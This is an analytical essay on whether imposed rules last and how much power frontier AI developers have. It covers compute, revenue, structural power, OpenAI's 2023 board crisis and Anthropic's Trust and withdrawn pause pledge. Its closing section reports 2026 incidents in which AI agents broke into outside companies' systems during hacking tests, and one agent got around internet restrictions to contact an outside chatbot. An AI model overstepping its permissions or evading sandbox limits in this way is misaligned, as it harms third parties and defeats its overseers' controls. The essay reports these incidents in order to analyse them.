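Imposed rules may fail because they do not suit the place. *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard, 2003) compared 49 countries and found that the way a country first received its formal law predicted how well its legal institutions worked. Countries did better when they adapted foreign law to local conditions or when their people already knew it. How a country received its law mattered more than whether that law came from the English, French or German tradition. But many of the countries with familiar law were settler colonies, such as Australia and Canada, which also differed from other colonies in many other ways.

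Other evidence suggests that content matters less than this explanation implies. Elkins and colleagues checked which of 112 topics different constitutions covered. Constitutions written under occupation matched the country's previous one on 80% of topics, compared with 81% for new constitutions in general. They resembled the occupier's constitution only slightly more than any two unrelated constitutions resemble each other. Foreign content can hardly explain their shorter lives if they contained so little of it, although two constitutions can cover the same topic and still say opposite things about it.

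Germany offers another test. Lecce and Ogliari (2019) argued that French reforms worked better in the parts of Prussia that were culturally closer to France, which they measured mainly by the share of Catholics. Edwards found that this effect disappeared once he allowed for the difference between west and east. In an early version of their German study, Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2009) concluded that the evidence did not support the idea that institutions cannot be "transplanted". Given the later criticism, the German evidence is best treated as inconclusive.

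Low legitimacy may explain some failures, but how a constitution was made is a poor guide to how it will fare. Foreign officers wrote Japan's and concealed their role, while Iraqis approved theirs in a referendum. What people later think of a rule may matter more, and that depends partly on how it treats them. This makes it hard to separate an explanation based on legitimacy from one based on who gains.

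Administrative weakness helps explain the outcome in Iraq, where the occupiers dismantled much of the state they needed. In Japan, the occupiers governed through existing ministries, which carried out a complicated land reform in a few years. But administrative weakness does not explain the outcomes in the American South or Sierra Leone. The Southern states needed a fair amount of administrative skill to disenfranchise Black voters through registrars, tests and tax records. In Sierra Leone, the programme delivered its grants and the villages built what they had planned.

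The most serious rival explanation is that occupiers end up in troubled places, where any constitution would be hard to sustain. This probably accounts for part of the gap between 13 and 17 years, but nobody has worked out how much. It cannot explain the Sierra Leone result, because the participating villages were chosen at random. It also does little to explain why Westphalia and Hesse-Kassel diverged after the same French reforms, or why Black registration in Mississippi rose so quickly after 1965.

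### Conditions that help an imposed rule last

The best-supported condition for an imposed institution to last is that its enforcer stays. Black voting in the South declined after federal protection ended and recovered within two years of that protection returning, and Afghanistan's constitution fell as American troops left. But enforcers are more likely to leave when resistance has made staying difficult, so some of the collapse that follows may be due to the resistance and would have happened even if they had stayed. Enforcement of AI rules can end without an announcement if a new government cuts the regulator's budget or stops bringing cases.

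As Cuba showed, if everyone relies on a lasting enforcer, nobody else learns to defend the rule. Prussia guarded the French abolition of guilds more dependably because it also wanted the guilds abolished and would have kept the rule without outside pressure.

There is moderate evidence that a rule is more likely to last if the old elite loses its resources. Japan's landlords lost their land and never regained their position, while Southern planters kept theirs and helped take the vote from the people who worked it. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's invariance result, in which an elite that keeps its wealth can use it to regain the influence a reform takes away. But Japan and the South differed in many other ways, including that Japan had just lost a war in which its cities burned. The Sierra Leone trial is also consistent with this claim but did not test it, because no group of villages received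 a version of the programme that reduced the chiefs' powers.

A group's ability to resist an imposed institution depends on the resources it can fight with. Dismissing Baathists from their jobs did not stop some of them from joining an insurgency. Similarly, a safety law that removes an AI company's director but leaves its capital, data centres and customers in place does little to reduce the company's ability to resist.

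The evidence that new beneficiaries help a rule last is also moderate. The new elite in the Rhineland kept the French civil code for most of a century under a ruler with its own legal tradition. But people who benefit from a rule also need the power to defend it. In 1877, Black Southerners had an enormous stake in the Fifteenth Amendment but little land, few friendly courts and no army. By 2013 they were much better able to defend their rights.

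The last condition is that some insiders who must work under the rule gain from keeping it. In Japan, parties of the left and right each had a part of the constitution to protect, and Iraq's largest parties live off the ministries that its constitution lets them share. This is the weakest of the four claims for predicting the future. Once a rule has lasted, insiders who gained from it are easy to find, and the scholars who used this reasoning in 2008 were too pessimistic about both countries. Insiders may also preserve only the parts that suit them, which is roughly what has happened in Iraq.

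## The power of frontier AI developers and what they depend on

The elites that outlasted outside reformers usually had land, offices or armed followers of their own. A frontier AI developer's strength comes mainly from chips, money, customers and specialised knowledge, much of which other companies supply. An estimate of its holding power has to include which of these resources it could lose.

### Computing capacity, owned and rented

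Four American companies own a large share of the world's AI computing capacity and are quickly adding more. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists their capital spending plans for 2026 as of October: $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Most of the money goes to AI, according to International Business Times Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*.

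Google and Meta train frontier models largely in their own data centres, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their capacity. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Less than a third went on serving customers, and most of the rest went on training, research and the company's own use of its models.

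Reports differ widely on how much Anthropic has committed to spend. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* gives more than $500 billion to six partners over a decade. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts the figure at nearly $900 billion. Part of the difference arises because some agreements depend on conditions, such as how much capacity a supplier delivers.

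A developer that rents computing capacity can lose it if the supplier ends the deal. InterCapital, an investor's blog, reports that SpaceX rents two large clusters to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month and that either side can leave with 90 days' notice. SpaceX also develops the rival Grok models. But Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so losing one supplier would probably slow it down without stopping it. Google owns its data centres, so it doesn't depend on a landlord, but it is more exposed to the obsolescing bargain, in which host governments gain leverage over a company once it has built facilities it can't move.

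Anthropic's suppliers also have reasons to protect it. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and Google has committed up to $40 billion. Both companies, along with Microsoft, sell Anthropic compute, resell its models and compete with it, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* points out. If Google suspended Anthropic over a safety breach, it would risk a contract worth about $114.5 billion over seven to ten years. Chips are scarce, so Google could probably find another customer, but that would not make up for a fall in the value of its Anthropic shares. Google therefore has much more to lose than the cloud provider in the earlier example.

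### Revenue and users

A developer with fast-growing revenue can afford to contest a rule for years, but many published revenue figures are uncertain. Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026 because it was about to sell shares to the public. OpenAI is still private, and its figures mostly come from leaks. The table draws on Daily Sabah for Anthropic's prospectus, on Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* for OpenAI's 2025 accounts, and on PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) for the third quarter.

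| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Basis of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | Prospectus |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion | Prospectus; half-year figures are normally unaudited |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | About $17 billion | $0.57 billion | Company's own figures, reported by the press |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | $20.92 billion | Leaked audited accounts |
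| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $10.9 billion | Press reports of an investor presentation, citing unnamed sources |

The two companies have also calculated revenue differently, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, so the comparison between them is rough. Errors in reported revenue can be large. Press reports in September put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $70 billion, but *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) puts it at nearly $50 billion that month and says OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. Annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gupta's *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*.

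Growth matters as much as size because it makes fixed penalties less effective. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026. If the cost of complying with the rule in the earlier durability calculation rose at that pace while the expected penalty grew by 10% a year, the rule would last less than a year instead of 2.3 years. But few companies can keep up such growth for long, and OpenAI's revenue was flat for two months that autumn.

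OpenAI reportedly told investors that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. A government that switched off such a service would annoy many voters. Most of those users pay nothing, though, and could move to a rival within minutes. Business customers may be harder to replace and slower to leave. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and some have built its models into their daily operations.

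### Expertise, private knowledge and government customers

Developers usually know more about their models than anyone who might regulate them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* (Kim, 2026) contrasts AI with the internet, whose basic protocols came from research the American government funded and directed. Private companies built frontier AI with private money, and industry produced nearly 90% of the notable models released in 2024. Governments therefore have little insight into where the technology is going.

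Kim adds that the companies do not fully understand their models either, because they often discover what a model can do only after building it. That reduces their advantage, but they can still test a model for months before anyone outside sees it. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, notes that the Trump administration's arrangements for examining frontier models before release were voluntary and that the tests were classified. A developer could withdraw from such an arrangement if the results became embarrassing.

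Kim's own remedy suggests that a government can manage without matching the developers' expertise. When genetically modified crops arrived in the 1990s, governments decided who had to show that a crop was safe before anyone could sell it, rather than building competing research programmes. A regulator can similarly make an AI developer produce evidence of safety, although the regulator still needs enough skilled staff to recognise bad evidence.

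Governments have also become customers, which gives them a reason to avoid a shutdown. Their reliance on developers was tested early in 2026, when the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, fell out with Anthropic over the military use of the company's models. By mid-June the department claimed to have moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers, Fortune (2026) reported. The department was a party to the dispute, so it may have exaggerated. If the claim is roughly right, a very large customer replaced within months most of what one developer had supplied.

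However, the department still depended on AI companies as a group. Officials can turn to other developers if a rule binds only one, but they have no substitute if a rule suspends all of them at once. The industry therefore has more holding power when it acts together than any single developer has alone.

### Structural power

The idea of structural power owes much to the political scientist Charles Lindblom. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), he argued that business has a privileged position in any market economy because governments leave it to decide matters the public cares about, such as how many people to employ and where to build. Politicians lose elections when those decisions go badly. Governments can forbid a company to do something, but they cannot easily order it to invest, so they have to offer it incentives.

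Lindblom developed the argument in a 1982 article, *The Market as Prison*. If a new rule makes an investment less profitable, companies invest less and people lose jobs. Nobody has to plan this as a punishment or threaten it. Officials who foresee it drop the rule before any company objects. This influence is hard to detect because the clearest evidence would be rules that nobody proposed.

AI investment is now large enough to have this effect. The four companies' planned investment for 2026 equals more than 2% of annual US output, although part of the money buys imported chips or pays for buildings abroad, and so adds little to American growth. Savers are exposed too, because seven large technology companies, most of them heavy investors in AI, made up roughly a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, at the end of 2025. A treasury official who thinks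 a licensing rule might make share prices fall has to consider tax receipts and pension funds as well as the developers. Chesterman thinks vast parts of the economy have come to depend on these companies' success.

Lindblom's critics replied that business often loses. David Vogel showed in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) that American companies repeatedly lost fights over environmental and consumer rules from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s. He argued that business is politically weakest when voters take prosperity for granted and strongest when they worry about the economy. If he is right, AI developers may find it easiest to resist regulation during a downturn, as long as people still see them as a source of growth.

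Investors' views could also weaken the mechanism. In November 2026, only 16% of the fund managers in a Bank of America survey wanted companies to increase capital spending, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. A rule that slowed every developer equally would cut spending that many shareholders already consider too high. Officials who assume that markets would punish any restraint on AI may be overestimating the industry's structural power, but the industry benefits as long as they act on that assumption.

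### What developers need from others

Every frontier developer depends on a few chip makers, some of which now own shares in a developer they supply. The Korea Times reported that Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC all took part in a $26 billion private share sale by Anthropic. Owning shares gives them a reason to keep supplying the company during a dispute, but they are also subject to governments that can forbid deliveries.

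Developers need electricity and land for data centres, so they depend on local politics. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an American survey in which opposition to local data centres rose by 12 percentage points in four months, among supporters of both parties. According to the Korea Times, AI arguably helped the Democrats, many of whom are sceptical of data centres, make large gains in the November 2026 midterm elections. People who oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity prices may care little about model safety, but developers still cannot ignore their votes.

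Most developers need investors because they spend more than they earn. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their most recent quarter than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS, and only Microsoft covered its own spending. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from the public in November, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion. They closed that day at just over $97, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). Woodward and Rogoyski call the developers commercially fragile because a loss of confidence could cut off their funding.

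Khan suggested that the rich may be bad at absorbing losses because they have commitments to meet, and Anthropic's contracts are an example. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity. Anthropic must pay for many parts of its agreements even if it does not use them. Its share sales in November raised about $107 billion. If a government suspended its models for a year after the capacity was delivered, payments on those five deals alone would use up nearly all of that money. Suppliers would probably renegotiate, because bankrupting a major customer would hurt them too, but the company could not comfortably wait for a friendlier government.

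OpenAI seems better able to wait as long as its service keeps running. Gupta reports that it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that were available to spend, it would cover operating losses at the third quarter's rate for about three years. A suspension would end the service's revenue and shorten that time considerably.

Skilled staff are scarce, and many of them could work elsewhere. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford University figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. American developers that rely on foreign recruits are exposed to both immigration policy and export law. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Because the company could not quickly separate users by nationality,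 it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later, a second letter from the department exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees from the requirement for one of the models.

Courts protect developers from unlawful orders and make them pay their debts. A company can ask a judge to block a regulator, and a two-year case may be worth bringing for the delay even if the company expects to lose. But the company relies on the same courts to protect its wealth, so it would gain little if people generally stopped obeying court orders.

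### Why a company is not like an occupied country's elite

A Southern planter in 1877 could keep his land and local authority with the help of armed neighbours, whatever Congress had written. An AI developer's director has no comparable fallback. The company exists because a government registered it, and its banks will freeze its accounts if the law requires it. *Silicon Sovereigns*, also by Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, accepts that today's technology companies lack the East India Company's military power but considers their cultural and political influence arguably greater.

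The American government also has an advantage over an occupying army because it will not leave. Local elites can wait for the army to go, but a developer has to wait for a change of administration or priorities. That may take only one election, and the developer can gain some influence over when the change comes by spending on elections.

However, the law that creates a company also limits what a government may do to it. In April 1952, President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most American steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. The steel companies had no soldiers either, but they got their mills back because Truman obeyed the court. Woodrow Wilson, by contrast, kept the railways he took over in December 1917 because Congress had passed a law in 1916 that allowed it.

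### Whether states or developers are stronger

Chesterman argues that states' authority "no longer maps neatly onto the sources of power that matter most". Private companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. A few of them control the computing capacity, cloud services and models on which everyone else relies. He sees a sign of this in the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted in 2024. In it, they committed to making their digital technology laws comply with international law, but only called on technology companies to respect human rights.

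Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) starts from a more extreme scenario and is more confident about the state's power over a company. It considers whether the first project to build AGI, meaning AI with general abilities at least comparable to a person's, might grow so powerful that it became in effect a world government. Forethought, a research organisation, thinks a private company is less likely to manage this than a government or group of governments, because the company's own government starts with far greater hard power, can monitor the company, and can take control of it by force or threaten to. The note is a work in progress and makes this argument in one paragraph, without historical evidence.

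*AI Researchers Don't Understand the State* makes a similar complaint, that people who work on AI treat governments as background to a competition between companies. It argues that a company that wanted to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI would have to overrule every government on Earth, and that governments would have no reason to allow this. This is a good objection to plans in which one well-meaning company decides the future alone, but it is much less relevant to whether a government will enforce a testing rule against a company without such ambitions.

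Chesterman and Forethought disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Chesterman writes that states keep formidable powers over markets, chips and the companies themselves. He is concerned with who makes the important decisions from day to day and whether governments have any incentive to use their powers for a common purpose. Forethought asks who would win if a government tried to take over a company. Even a government that was sure to win could leave nearly every decision about safety to the company.

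Suppose, for example, that Washington could force a developer to withdraw a model and the developer could not resist. Withdrawal would prevent an expected $20 billion of harm but cost customers and investors $30 billion. A government that weighed the harm against the cost would leave the model on sale, even though it could force the withdrawal. If rivals could replace the model quickly and the cost fell to $10 billion, the same government would act. Politicians may hold back even when the benefit exceeds the cost, because they expect blame for a visible disruption and little credit for preventing an accident.

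In Khan's terms, the government in this example can inflict almost any loss on the developer but is unwilling to absorb much loss itself. Forethought's comparison covers only the ability to inflict loss, which is half of holding power. The same distinction helps explain the events of June 2026, when the Commerce Department's order took Anthropic's two most advanced models away from users around the world. The order is hard to reconcile with the idea that states cannot constrain such companies. International access to the more widely used model returned after 19 days, with tighter safeguards.

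Forethought and Kim still disagree about monitoring. Forethought assumes that a government can see what a company is doing and will step in once the company is clearly becoming extremely powerful. If Kim is right that governments cannot see where the technology is heading, they might notice too late. A delay would be more serious in Forethought's own scenario, where a sufficiently rapid improvement in AI could give a project an enormous advantage unless others acted quickly. Forethought's argument about hard power therefore depends on inspectors, reporting duties or informants revealing a sudden advance early enough for the government to act.

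### Washington, Brussels and a single American state

Much of the dispute comes from speaking of "the state" as if all governments had the same leverage. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. Most other governments cannot build a substitute or cut off a developer's main supplies.

| Authority | What it can withhold from an American developer | What makes that costly or difficult |
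|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Chips, export licences, federal contracts, permission to operate | Courts, elections, and its own reliance on AI for defence and growth |
| European Union | Access to its market | European users' reliance on American models, and possible trade retaliation |
| A single US state | Land, power connections, state contracts, permission to sell there | Congress can override its laws, and other states compete for investment |

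The bank rescues of 2008 show that a company's ability to resist a government can depend on where it earns its income. *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts in the United Kingdom and the United States* (Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke, 2014) compares the rescues in the two countries. American officials wanted all the large banks to accept public capital, including healthy ones that did not want it. The healthy banks gave in because their future profits depended on the American market and its regulators. British ministers wanted a similar scheme, but HSBC refused to take part. It earned most of its money outside Britain, so it could risk displeasing the British government.

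An American developer that relies on federal permissions and American customers resembles the American banks in its dealings with the US government, but it may be closer to HSBC in its dealings with the European Union. The EU's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or about 11 days' revenue. Exclusion from the European market would hurt a developer far more, though how much would depend on its share of income from Europe, and European companies would lose the service too.

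European governments also have to consider Washington's control over the same companies. After the June order, the French president warned that they could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. When a French regulator negotiates with an American developer, Washington can overrule what the company promises. If Europe developed alternatives to protect itself from that risk, its threat to exclude American developers would also become more credible, because its hospitals and companies would have other models to use.

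## Boards, trusts and voluntary commitments

A constraint can also be part of a company's own governance. A charity or trust may have the right to choose a developer's directors, and those directors can dismiss the chief executive without asking a regulator or a court. The directors can also demand internal documents that officials never see. But after an unpopular decision, they still need the company's staff, investors and suppliers to keep working with them.

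### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity whose mission was to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money, with a cap on their returns. The charity's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission, not to investors. By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion and supplied the data centres, but it had no seat on the board.

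Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: chief executive Sam Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the outside directors dismissed Altman in a video call and removed Brockman as chair. Their four votes out of six were enough for both decisions. They announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned that evening, and three senior researchers also left.

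On Saturday, Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return. An OpenAI executive told staff in a memo that the board had fired Altman over a breakdown in communication, not over safety or financial wrongdoing.

Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video company Twitch. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft.

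On Monday, most of OpenAI's staff threatened in a letter to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined him. Altman may not have got everything he wanted, since he and Brockman stayed off the new board at first and he accepted an investigation into the events.

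### Power or poor communication

Nobody seriously disputed the board's right to dismiss Altman. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. According to the summary, WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, that the dismissal came from a loss of trust rather than concern about product safety, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. WilmerHale also criticised the old directors for acting quickly, without warning the main parties or giving Altman a chance to respond. Altman rejoined the board on the day OpenAI published the summary.

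One explanation for the reversal is that the directors had little actual power. They had less money, fewer alternatives and fewer allies than their opponents, and could not wait as long. Microsoft could hire the staff, had the chips they needed and held a licence to OpenAI's technology, while the board could not replace 700 people. Many employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale at risk.

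The other explanation is that the board lost people it could have won over. It never gave the staff or Microsoft an account of Altman's conduct that they could check. Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter, even though they had supplied much of the evidence against him. Employees who might have sided with the board had no common standard for judging whether his conduct justified dismissal, which is the problem Weingast thought a clear rule could solve.

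If the board failed mainly because it communicated poorly, a large part of the staff would have stayed had it documented its case, briefed Microsoft and lined up a successor who wanted the job. If it failed mainly because it lacked power, these steps would have changed little, because the share sale and Microsoft's investment would still have depended on stability. Investors began pressing for Altman's return within a day, which favours the second explanation. It is harder to explain by money alone why nearly all the staff signed, and some probably did so because everyone around them had.

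The board was secretive partly because it was weak. Toner said in 2024 that the directors had expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he learned of their plans. A board that could have survived a month of open conflict would have had time to investigate and explain its decision. Hardly anyone defended the decision, probably because the board communicated poorly, and the directors lacked the power to hold out until someone did.

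The staff never had to carry out their threat, so nobody knows how many would have left. That December, Business Insider reported that many of them had not wanted to work for Microsoft. But in a game of chicken, a threat only has to be believable enough to make the other side give way.

### What the attorneys general obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The charity that controlled the subsidiary would have kept shares but lost control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have gone to court to block the change. After talks with both offices, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the charity would stay in control.

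Both attorneys general allowed the restructuring in October 2025, with conditions. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only the mission. A safety committee of the Foundation can halt a model's release, and its chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance. In exchange, the restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%.

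The officials had an advantage that most regulators lack, because OpenAI needed their consent by a certain date. In a $40 billion funding round, the Japanese investor SoftBank could have cut the total to $20 billion if the restructuring was not complete by the end of 2025. Officials could therefore put some of OpenAI's private funding at risk by blocking the restructuring, even though OpenAI, unlike the East India Company, did not need public money.

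The attorneys general lost much of that leverage when the restructuring was completed, because OpenAI no longer needed their approval. If OpenAI broke the conditions now, they would have to take it to court. The Foundation's right to replace directors is also similar to the right that failed in 2023. When the restructuring took effect, almost all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so the job of disciplining the company fell mostly to the people running it. The real additions are a separate chair for the safety committee and two outside enforcers who can rely on a written agreement.

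### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic was a public benefit corporation from the start, but that status gives the public little protection. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with large enough stakes can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* concedes that the legal form allows directors to consider the public without making them accountable to it. The company created the Trust to provide that accountability.

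The Trust has places for five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. It owns a special class of stock, Class T. This stock pays nothing, but it lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, puts this at four seats out of seven. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to find directors willing to do it.

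A single vacancy can remove the Trust's majority. In early October, the pseudonymous writer loops reported in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that one of the four board seats the Trust fills was empty. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. Until the trustees filled the seat, he could have won a vote even if every director the Trust had chosen opposed him.

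It is less clear who can change the Trust's terms. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected most changes to need the trustees' agreement, but that under "failsafe" provisions a large enough supermajority of stockholders could alter the Trust or its powers without that agreement. The required majority rises as the Trust gains seats, but Anthropic did not publish the figures. The charter that loops examined contains no such override, so the provision is presumably in the trust agreement, which is not public.

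Anthropic's founders became important to that question when the company went public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose. Employees receive a separate class of stock that carries votes only on limited matters. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them.

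If he is right, the arrangement resembles what happened informally at OpenAI, where staff with no vote overturned the board's decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic's founders and staff could reach a similar result by voting, without a crisis. Khan would probably expect such a structure to last, because it gives the people with actual power a legal way to prevail. But for the same reason, the Trust may be unable to stop the company from doing something its founders and staff both want.

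The founders' control can lapse. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, the company takes back their special share without payment after a further 450 days. The Trust would keep its seats, so its position could be stronger in ten years than it is now.

The Trust is known to have used its power only to appoint directors. They include Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The Trust is not publicly known to have removed a director or overruled management. Bilanz reports that the Trust can block important decisions, while Anthropic's 2023 account mentions only a right to be notified of some of them.

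This record could mean that the Trust agrees with management, that management avoids provoking it, or that it is too weak to object. The choice of trustees gives some reason to worry about the last. Anthropic's board picked the original five, who included Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, and existing trustees elect new ones. The four serving in October 2026 were the head of a global health charity, the head of a defence think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Mowshowitz thinks the Trust now looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

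The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the Trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. One such move is weak evidence of capture. But a trustee who might want an executive job later has a reason not to annoy the executives, and barring trustees from such jobs for several years after they leave the Trust would remove that reason.

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

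In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised safeguards it would have in place before training or releasing more capable models. Its central pledge was to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026; Transformer, *The end of voluntary pauses*, 2026). Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

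Anthropic gave competition as its reason, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. A developer in this position lacks assurance that others will stop too, a problem that Kelsall and vom Hau thought the game of chicken left out.

The argument also suits a company that wants to keep growing, so it is hard to know how sincerely Anthropic makes it. A good test would be whether Anthropic supports a binding rule when one is available, even if the rule burdens it more than its rivals. Its behaviour has at least been consistent. According to Mowshowitz, its prospectus says that it will bring in outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does.

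Whatever the motive, the policy did not stay in force. Anthropic had written it and could change it, and the company dropped the pledge at about the time when keeping it might have become expensive. Under the previous version, the board approved changes after consulting the Trust, but the trustees had no veto.

### The pauses of 2026

Within six months, both companies had nevertheless paused some of their work. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company then stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) aimed at products for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic had found that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Its *Improving our alignment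 and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted outside evaluations of hacking skills and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September after an agent in a training run got around internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. Later that month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within what users had authorised it to do.

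No authority had ordered the pauses, and rivals kept releasing models during them. The pauses are therefore evidence against the strong claim that competition makes any restraint by a single company impossible. They also raise a problem for Anthropic's argument in February, since OpenAI stopped work without waiting for the others.

Outside pressure probably explains much of the summer pauses. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the matter quiet. Breaking into another company's systems can lead to lawsuits or prosecution. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, was investigating several AI companies by the end of September. A developer that cared only about money might well have paused for two weeks to find out what had gone wrong.

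The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of internal restraint. OpenAI found the fault in its own tests before release and gave up the revenue the model would have earned. But an AI agent that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, and another incident so soon after the Hugging Face incident would have been very damaging. Gupta's article on OpenAI's revenue mentions that the company has since launched GPT-6.2, so the loss was a delay of weeks or months.

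A pause would be stronger evidence if it concerned a danger that no outsider knew about and that would not have put off customers, and if it caused the company a lasting loss of market share. None of the pauses of 2026 clearly meets all of those conditions. They also differ from a constraint in that each company decided for itself when the danger had passed.

### Evaluators inside the companies

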